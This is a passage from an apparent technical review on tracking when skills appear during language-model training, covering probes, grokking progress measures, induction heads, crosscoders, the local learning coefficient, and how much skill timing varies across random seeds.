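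A probe's control should test for the shortcut the probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

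### Information that a model carries but does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. The researcher chose the property and fitted the probe to find it, but the model's later layers may not use that information. For example, a model might encode how many brackets are open but predict the next bracket from only the last few characters.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They remove the part of the activity that encodes it, let the model finish its computation, and compare the change in the answer with the change from removing randomly chosen parts of the same size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) relies on such interventions because trained networks can carry readable information that doesn't affect their answers. Interventions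 can also miss information that the model does use. If two components do the same job, removing one may have little effect.

Information that a model represents but doesn't use could be a valuable early warning or a false alarm, because the model may learn to act on it much later or never. A probe at one checkpoint can't distinguish between these cases, so a developer would need to examine several past runs to learn how often the behaviour followed.

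### RoBERTa and the start of probing across training

In *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues extended earlier work by Chiang and colleagues into a systematic study of what a model learns and when. They retrained RoBERTa, a Facebook model that fills in missing words, for one million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. To test grammar, they trained linear probes on a weighted mix of all the layers' activity. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on fixed random vectors, one for each word. To test facts, common sense and reasoning, they used the model's own predictions, such as the word it put in the gap in "You can use [gap] to bathe your dog".

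The model made 97% of its total improvement on the grammar probes in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of the run to reach 97% of its best score. It never learned many of the reasoning tasks. It compared the sizes of objects no better than chance, and it did best on a test of "always" and "never" before training began. The model learned skills in broadly the same order when the researchers changed the training text.

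In this study, probing the model's internal activity did not clearly detect skills earlier than testing its behaviour. The team also ran BLiMP, which needs no probes, and most of its tests reached the 97% mark about as early as the probes or earlier. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests cover different points of grammar. The researchers also had to choose every property in advance and could set the 97% mark only after training ended.

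### Modular addition: a signal 8,000 steps ahead

A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily while a skill forms, even if test accuracy doesn't move. The best-known examples come from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

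The researchers took the finished network apart to find out how it added. It had learned to treat each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines two numbers with a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over five frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest total. To check this account, the researchers removed everything from the output except these cosine terms, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably.

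They turned these checks into two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the general method takes shape.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove the five key frequencies. Memorised answers should draw a little on every frequency, so they survive the removal. Answers that come from the general method don't, so excluded loss rises as the network starts to rely on it.

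Applied to the saved checkpoints, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

Excluded loss therefore began to rise about 8,000 steps before the loss on unseen pairs dropped. The drop came late because the memorised answers were still interfering. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, removed them only after the general method was complete.

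This is a long lead, but the researchers found it in hindsight, because they took the five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) from the finished network. Another run might settle on different ones. Two other measures in the study needed less prior knowledge but were less useful. One tracks how strongly the network concentrates on a few frequencies, whichever they are, and it rose sharply only during cleanup. The other, the sum of the squared parameters, fell smoothly during circuit formation, but that doesn't show what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues add that they had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

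*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. The review also covers later work on grokking, which Varma and colleagues (2023) explained as competition between a memorising and a general solution, with weight decay favouring the more efficient one. They correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution after further training on too little data. Another team induced or prevented grokking by changing the size of the starting parameters, and also found it outside arithmetic. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) points to examples of grokking in other kinds of network, which rules out an explanation specific to transformers, the design behind most language models.

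The delay doesn't always occur. When Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough data, its losses on training pairs and unseen pairs fell together. Language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so a long period of memorising followed by a jump may be less common in them.

### Induction heads: a signal at the same moment

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that forms in ordinary language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Two heads work together:

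1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attaches to each token some information about the token before it. "Dursley" now carries a trace of "Mrs".
2. When the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head looks for tokens that carry a trace of "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and raises its probability.

The researchers tracked two scores through the training of 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The prefix-matching score measures how well a head performs this search. To compute this score, they fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured how much of the head's attention went to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. The in-context learning score measures how much the model benefits from having read more of a text, by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th.

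In models with at least two layers, both scores changed abruptly in the same window, at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before this window, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, so the 500th token's predicted probability was typically 1.5 times that of the 50th, and the gap stayed at that level for the rest of training. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss. It also made some predictions worse. For example, the models became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

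Two experiments support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved. The researchers changed the design so that a single layer could compare the current token with the one before each earlier token. In-context learning then improved abruptly in one-layer models, and the abrupt improvement in two-layer models came earlier than it had without the change. In small models without the layers that process each token separately, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, from about 15 checkpoints per model.

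*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence from models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. Switching off their induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest perform much worse, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This confirms that induction heads matter in larger models, although the test used artificial sequences with copying-like patterns, where these heads should matter most.

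The prefix-matching score didn't move noticeably before behaviour did, so it gives little or no advance warning. Its advantage over the measures for modular addition is that a tester can run it on any new model without first reverse-engineering it. The tester still has to know about induction heads, which researchers discovered in finished models.

An earlier sign might come from previous-token heads, since the induction head needs their output. The timing may also be partly predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of parameter space, and observed that only three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length of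 the training texts roughly quadruples that time. Nanda and colleagues lacked this kind of calculation, but it covers only one mechanism on a minimal task, and in real training the timing of such attention patterns also depends on chance.

### Crosscoders: following features across checkpoints

Probes and progress measures find only what researchers have chosen to look for. Dictionary learning instead tries to express the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set, where each feature ideally stands for something recognisable. Researchers can fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, but they must then match the features at one checkpoint to those at the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this matching is error-prone, because even dictionaries that differ only in their random seed contain partly different features.

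A crosscoder avoids the problem by fitting one dictionary to many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were the first to use one to follow training. They ran the same text through 32 of the 154 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and recorded the activity in a middle layer. Let a_t(x) be the activity of checkpoint t on token x. The crosscoder first combines all 32 recordings into a single list of feature strengths:

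f(x) = σ(Σ E_t·a_t(x) + b)

The function σ sets most strengths to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activity from this shared list, using a separate table of directions D_t for each checkpoint:

rebuilt a_t(x) = D_t·f(x) + c_t

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to rebuild the original activity as closely as possible, with a penalty on the use of features. The penalty on feature i at checkpoint t depends on the feature's strength times the length of its direction in D_t. If a feature doesn't help describe an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there almost to zero. The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint, and plotting that length across checkpoints shows the feature's learning curve.

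Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. At the same point, the directions of most features shifted to almost right angles from their earlier ones, which is one reason to fit a new probe at each checkpoint.

Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is a high share, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000. Even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in only 66% of the checkpoints.

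More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which explains about 10% of the variation. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, about 21 to 210 billion tokens into training.

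Those dates are much later than the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, but the models and measures differ. The prefix-matching score detects one general head that can copy any token, while a crosscoder may split induction into many features for particular patterns, some of them rare. The measure affects when an internal mechanism appears to form, just as the test format affects when a model appears to learn a fact.

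To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues calculated how much each one contributes to a task. For a test of agreement between subject and verb, they compare a sentence with a copy in which the crucial word is different:

contribution of feature i = (strength in the original − strength in the copy) × (change in the score per unit of strength)

If a feature for plural subjects has a strength of 3 in the original and 0 in the copy, and each unit of strength adds 0.2 to the score for the right verb, the feature contributes 0.6. Ge and colleagues conclude that feature development is causally connected to performance. The calculation assumes that the score changes in proportion to the feature's strength, so it only estimates what an intervention would show. It also measures the contribution at the checkpoint being studied. A feature that already raises the score at that checkpoint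 helps explain an improvement but doesn't help predict it in advance.

The team also found that the models first learned simple statistics of the text and then formed features. This fits the early phase that Chang and colleagues observed, when models' predictions resembled word frequencies. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that a few simple statistics explain 86% to 98% of the variation in models' predictions at the peak of that phase, so an observer could have detected the phase from the predictions alone.

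*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the method to pairs and triples of checkpoints, including some that Pythia reached after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, as more general detectors, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, replaced detectors for particular tokens. A developer who treated every new feature as a warning that the model's behaviour was about to change would therefore get many false alarms.

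An analyst can fit a crosscoder without first naming a skill, but someone has to interpret the features afterwards, and Ge and colleagues' larger dictionary has 98,304 of them. When the crosscoder is fitted to the whole run, later checkpoints also influence which features it finds. To use a crosscoder during training, a developer would have to refit it as new checkpoints arrived, then show that features for a skill appear before the skill does.

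### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for new skills in the way the loss falls. They follow the loss on each token separately instead of averaging. Since predicting a single token may take several skills that arrive at different times, they also split each token's loss by direction of movement through the space of parameters, using a method called POLCA:

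1. At regular intervals, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out those already found. A small step in such a direction changes the loss a great deal.
2. For each token and direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction.
3. Add up these changes over training to get one curve for each token and direction.
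4. Drop the directions in which the average loss rose over the whole run, and then drop the tokens whose loss rose in a given direction.
5. For each remaining direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The estimate in step 2 is

change in loss ≈ (slope of the token's loss in the direction) × (distance moved in it) + a correction for curvature

If the slope along one direction is −3 and the parameters move by 0.1 in that direction, the token's loss changes by −0.3 before the correction. If movement in another direction adds 0.3, the token's total loss stays flat, although the model has improved in one respect.

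The researchers tested the method on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew that carrying was a separate skill and checked whether any group consisted mainly of digits that need a carried 1, such as the tens digit of 358 + 274. They also counted the groups whose breakthrough came after step 1,000, by which time the ordinary loss curve had flattened.

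| What they grouped by | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in each token's loss | 52% | 0% |
| Change due to each single parameter | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Ordinary loss curves separated the four digit positions but not the carries, so splitting the loss by direction revealed something new. The 97% figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because it is the best result from many groups in many directions. The carry group in one of the two leading directions was 90% pure, still far above 51%.

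The count of hidden breakthroughs is less certain. The researchers date a breakthrough to the point where this expression is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

For a falling curve, this is largest where the drop ends. If they applied the formula exactly as printed to the loss, some breakthroughs that began before step 1,000 would count as later ones.

A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results. Of 26 directions, 22 had at least one group that the researchers could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, phrases that rename a noun, like "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, grew", moved opposite to similar phrases in lists. Some groups improved suddenly in one direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. The evidence is weaker than for arithmetic, because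 the researchers had no list of true skills to check against and chose the final labels by hand.

The study shows that part of the loss can change suddenly while the total changes smoothly. It doesn't establish that the sudden change comes before better answers, since it may simply be when the model learns the skill. The analyst can form the groups without naming a skill, but step 4 uses the end of the run to decide which directions to keep. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps, whereas most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. They say the main obstacles for larger models are the frequency of checkpoints and the computation needed to find the directions.

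### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data fix a model's parameters. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Take all the settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks roughly as

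volume ∝ ε^λ

Each direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds ½ to λ, and a direction in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss adds nothing. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is ½ rather than 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 then shrinks the volume by a factor of 10, compared with 100 if the data fixed both parameters. *Patterning* (2026) treats λ as a measure of complexity: among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian statistics favours the one with the lowest λ.

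Nobody can measure this volume directly in a model with billions of parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) sets out the usual estimate, in which a program takes many small random steps around the trained parameters, with a pull towards low loss and back to the starting point, and records the loss along the way:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at the visited settings − loss at the trained setting)

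nβ sets how strongly the steps are pulled towards low loss. In a direction where the loss is a parabola, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives the ½ that the definition requires. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the steps may drift to a different solution if nβ is too small, but a large nβ limits exploration and makes the estimate noisy.

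*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses plateaus in the estimated λ to identify five stages in the training of a small language model. The first four coincided with learning word pairs, learning longer sequences, forming previous-token heads and forming induction heads. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists that stage's main change as undetermined. The researchers could find the stages without knowing about any skill, but they had to search for known changes to interpret them. The plateaus coincided with those changes, so they gave no clear advance warning.

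Researchers have since estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but without a known mechanism to compare it with. Ji and colleagues identified one by using interventions to work out how Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model matches brackets. They then measured the loss around all 144 of the model's components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks) at all 154 checkpoints. By the end of training, the model chose the right closing bracket in 59.5% of cases. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often also allowed. When the choice was only among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

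If a component becomes more important to the task, the data should fix its parameters more tightly. Ji and colleagues tested this by comparing changes in each component's total curvature, a simpler quantity than λ, with changes in how much the answer depended on that component. The median correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.51, but much of that correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. A count of tightly fixed directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it didn't follow the growth of components in the bracket mechanism after they had formed.

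Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual estimate at this scale. With standard settings, the random steps moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer measured the trained solution. With settings strict enough to prevent this, the result reflected only the pull back to the starting point. They therefore kept their own steps within a region where the predictions stayed the same. Earlier estimates for large models need to be checked for the same problem before anyone relies on them.

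The correlation of 0.51 compares changes over the same interval, so it isn't evidence that the geometry changes first. To test whether it does, researchers could compare each change in curvature with the change in behaviour one or more checkpoints later. Even if the geometry clearly changed first, a developer would learn only when to look more closely, because a change in λ for the whole model doesn't show which skill is behind it.

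## How far the timing of a skill is chance

A single training run shows when one model acquired a skill, but not whether the same model, trained again with a different seed, would have acquired it at the same time, or at all. Researchers have to repeat the run to find that out, and change the training to learn what the skill depends on. Across repeated runs of small models, average scores vary little, but the point at which a model first manages a particular task varies much more. Some small models never manage a task that others of the same size do.

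### Fifty runs that mostly agree

Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new models for the PolyPythias collection, nine at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and added them to the five original Pythia runs. Each new seed changes all the random choices at once, so researchers can't use these runs to separate the effects of those choices. Researchers have also repeated the training of larger models, including ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the checkpoints of those runs are not public.

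Among models of the same size, nearly all seeds had similar accuracy on common multiple-choice tests throughout training. Models of every size began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Probes for parts of speech, names and other linguistic information improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

Models with the same average score can still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

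κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Agreement with the original run, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Early in training, models may all tend to give the same wrong answers, so the early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge.

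Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five runs of each model size, trained with different seeds, gave to every possible next token. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became more alike as they learned word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, although every run's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the runs ended further apart than they had started. If rare skills behave like rare words, runs with different seeds will differ most on rare skills, which an average score is most likely to hide.

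*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* found more similarity between models. From step 80 on, the probabilities its newly trained models gave to words had correlations of at least 0.93, even across three architectures. The two results are compatible, because models that rank words alike but differ in confidence have a high correlation. The new models also trained for only 4,000 steps.

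Some skills vary more from run to run than others. In three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the average score on broad benchmarks differed by at most 0.5 points, while the score on the BLiMP grammar test differed by up to 1.6.

### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the 50 PolyPythias runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were outliers. Their loss spiked, their accuracy suddenly dropped, and they finished far below the other eight runs of that size.

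Van der Wal and colleagues looked in the parameters for earlier signs of trouble. They summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the overall size of its parameters, then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to an earlier state. They deviated from the normal pattern long before their test scores fell.

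This isn't yet a usable warning. The researchers needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training, to predict final accuracy. The evidence also comes from only two failed runs. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, the states explained only 3% of the variation in final accuracy.

Even the normal 410-million-parameter runs changed state at very different times. The timing of one change had a standard deviation of about 24,000 steps, compared with less than 4,000 for the smaller models. A run can therefore be well ahead of or behind the others internally and still finish with a similar score.

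### When a model first gets one example right

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same 50 runs to date individual skills. They reduced each task to a single example with one correct next token:

- Copying: finish the second copy of a string.
- Repetition: complete a split word, such as "atten-" with "tion", that appeared earlier in the text.
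- Pattern completion: give the next entry in a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people.

The study counted a skill as acquired if the correct token was the model's most probable next token at the final checkpoint. It then searched for the first checkpoint where this was true.

All ten runs of each size learned to copy at 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely among runs of the same size. With ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

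In the runs examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the measure was a probability, which can rise gradually.

Part of the variation in when a skill appears comes from testing it with only one example. Within a single run, the model learned to copy different strings at different times. In a test with several strings, only seven of the ten largest models could copy them all. A benchmark averages over many examples, so early and late dates partly cancel out. This helps explain why average scores in PolyPythias look so regular.

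### What a binary search can miss

Testing all 154 checkpoints of 50 runs would take 7,700 tests per task. Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search instead:

1. Test the final checkpoint. If the answer is wrong, record the skill as never acquired.
2. Test the checkpoint halfway through the list.
3. If the answer is right, continue in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half.
4. Repeat until a wrong answer and a right one are next to each other, and take the step midway between them.

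This takes at most about nine tests per run. It assumes that a model never loses a skill it has acquired. The researchers report that this held for their tasks, but it doesn't hold in general. Chang and colleagues, for example, found tokens that a model learned to predict, forgot and learned again.

Suppose a model has a skill from checkpoint 40 to 60, loses it, and has it again from checkpoint 120. The search tests checkpoint 77, gets a wrong answer, and looks only at later checkpoints. It dates the skill to checkpoint 120 and misses the earlier period. If the model had lost the skill for good after checkpoint 60, the search would record that the model never had the skill.

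Losing a skill can therefore make the recorded date too late but never too early, and a late date is the worse error for an early warning. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) avoids the problem by testing every checkpoint of nine Pythia runs with 14 million parameters. For larger models, running the binary search and then testing a sample of the checkpoints before the date it gives would take less compute than testing every checkpoint.

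### Searching for the right attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues argue that a skill appears abruptly because the model has to learn which earlier tokens to attend to. To copy a string, for instance, it has to attend to the matching position in the original.

They tested this by inserting attention patterns from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint just before it, changing nothing else. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability, so the earlier checkpoint could do much of the remaining computation once it had the right patterns. The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat, because they chose the 16 heads that helped most on that same example. It also used patterns from a later checkpoint, so it could not have been used to predict the jump.

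They trained small models on an artificial task to find out why some patterns are hard to learn. The input is 16 random bits, and each of 16 output bits records whether the number of ones at three particular input positions is odd. Attending to only two of the three positions doesn't help, because the missing bit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged. So the loss stays flat until the model finds all three.

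The number of possible combinations gives a rough idea of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Small models could learn the three-position version but made almost no progress on the eight-position one in 10,000 steps. With attention biased towards the correct positions, models learned it in under 1,000 steps. Longer inputs also slowed learning in a second artificial task, even though the rule stayed the same.

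More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, which would explain why larger models succeed earlier. In a simplified version of this idea, a model has a fixed chance h of finding the pattern in every 1,000 steps. The chance that it still hasn't found the pattern after n such periods is

P(not found) = (1 − h)^n

For a Pythia run of 143,000 steps this gives:

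| Chance per 1,000 steps | Average time to find the pattern | Runs that never find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 steps | 24% |
| 2% | 50,000 steps | 6% |
| 4% | 25,000 steps | 0.3% |

With a higher chance per step, skills would therefore appear earlier and fewer runs would never acquire them. The researchers observed both effects in larger models. Baherwani and colleagues also cite a formal theory by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) of how a task's structure affects when small transformers learn such patterns.

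The simplified model can't be right for every pattern. It implies that the dates' standard deviation is about as large as their average, so three runs would rarely agree. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads formed at nearly the same time across three seeds in each of six training set-ups. A formula based on batch size and context length predicted the dates well. Induction heads help with almost any text, so every batch may push the model towards them, while a rarer pattern may depend more on luck. No study has tested this explanation directly.

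### Runs that end in two groups

A run that never acquires a skill differs from the others in its final score as well as its timing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied such differences with far more seeds than PolyPythias has. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group, with few in between.

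If a fraction p of the runs succeeds, the average score is

average = p × (average of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (average of failed runs)

Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 2%. If the share of successful runs rises from 30% to 60% as models get larger, the average score rises from 28% to 55%. A researcher who trains only one model of each size might see 2% followed by 90% and conclude that the skill needs the larger size. In the addition experiment, models with one layer never succeeded, but some with three layers did, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The skill did require a minimum size, but a smaller one than single runs would suggest.

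For a test closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They retrained the model from 80 different resets for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored near zero. At 10% their scores split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored about 25% or more.

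Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model failed to answer in the required format. The split therefore mainly reflects whether the model learned the format, not how well it knew the subjects. With 10% MMLU, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above the guessing level in every run, but it also made five passes through the data instead of two, so size alone may not explain the difference.

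The two groups were also visible in the loss on MMLU answers, so they aren't only a product of all-or-nothing scoring. But the loss on the training text formed a single smooth group, so a developer watching only that loss couldn't have told which group a run belonged to.

Larger models don't always agree more with each other. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

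### Blocking a structure before it forms

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) changed the training of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, to find out what a skill depends on. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads start to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Across three seeds, this structure appeared suddenly between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and accuracy on BLiMP rose shortly afterwards.

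To test whether the grammar score depended on the structure, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Treatment of the structure | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
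| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

There is evidence that suppressing the structure didn't lower the BLiMP score just by making the whole model worse. Models in which the structure was encouraged had even higher loss, but their BLiMP score didn't fall. Suppressed models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have handled some of the grammar in another way. Among ordinary runs, models with more of the structure were no better at language, so measuring the structure in one finished model would be a poor way to judge that model's grammar.

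Suppressing the structure briefly made it appear earlier and more strongly, although the benefit for the loss faded with longer training. Continuing the suppression past roughly step 6,000, when the models began to rely on a competing strategy, prevented the structure's sudden rise. An early difference between runs could therefore become permanent.

Testing an intervention also requires repeated runs. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* reports that the benefit of a warm-up on artificial languages varied widely across three identical runs, and only one of its set-ups with 154-million-parameter models helped consistently.

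In one of the least stable set-ups, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found 1,000 steps of warm-up more promising than 500 or 2,000, though it had only three runs of each length. When Baherwani and colleagues tried similar warm-ups with four seeds, models tended to learn repetition earlier but showed no consistent gain in completing numbered lists.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

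A late date can also mean that the model already had the skill but the test didn't bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using small models that draw coloured shapes from a description. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Two other methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. One exaggerated the colour in the prompt, and the other strengthened the parts of the model's internal activity that represented "blue" and "small". The ability therefore formed at nearly the same time in every run, and chance mainly affected when, or whether, an ordinary prompt could bring it out.

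The methods that strengthen "blue" and "small" failed before about step 6,000, so they must rely on something the model had learned by then, even if they also give it part of the answer. With photographs of faces, ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat failed throughout 2 million steps, but changing the model's internal activity worked from about step 500,000.

Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general have such hidden abilities, but they tested only image models on simple combinations. The attention experiment by Baherwani and colleagues provides related evidence from language models, but this evidence is weaker because the experiment used patterns from a later checkpoint. A developer testing for a dangerous skill still has good reason to try stronger methods than ordinary prompts, since a model may have the skill even when a prompt fails to elicit it.

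### The same order on different dates

Liu, Sun and colleagues found that skills appear in a stable order across models. This order can remain stable even if the date of each skill varies from run to run, as long as the skills are far enough apart. Suppose two skills appear 40 billion tokens apart on average, and each date varies independently with a standard deviation of 15 billion tokens. Their order will reverse in only about 3% of runs. If they are 5 billion tokens apart on average, it will reverse in about 41%. In the artificial bit task, an extreme case, the 16 output bits are about equally hard, and models trained with different seeds learned them in different orders.

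An invented example shows what this means for someone watching a single run. Three runs of the same model acquire three skills after the following numbers of tokens, in billions:

| Skill | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Continuing a numbered list | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 60 | 160 | 120 |

Run 1 alone can't show that the order is stable. If all orders were equally likely, the three runs would agree only once in 36 times, so the other two runs provide real evidence of stability.

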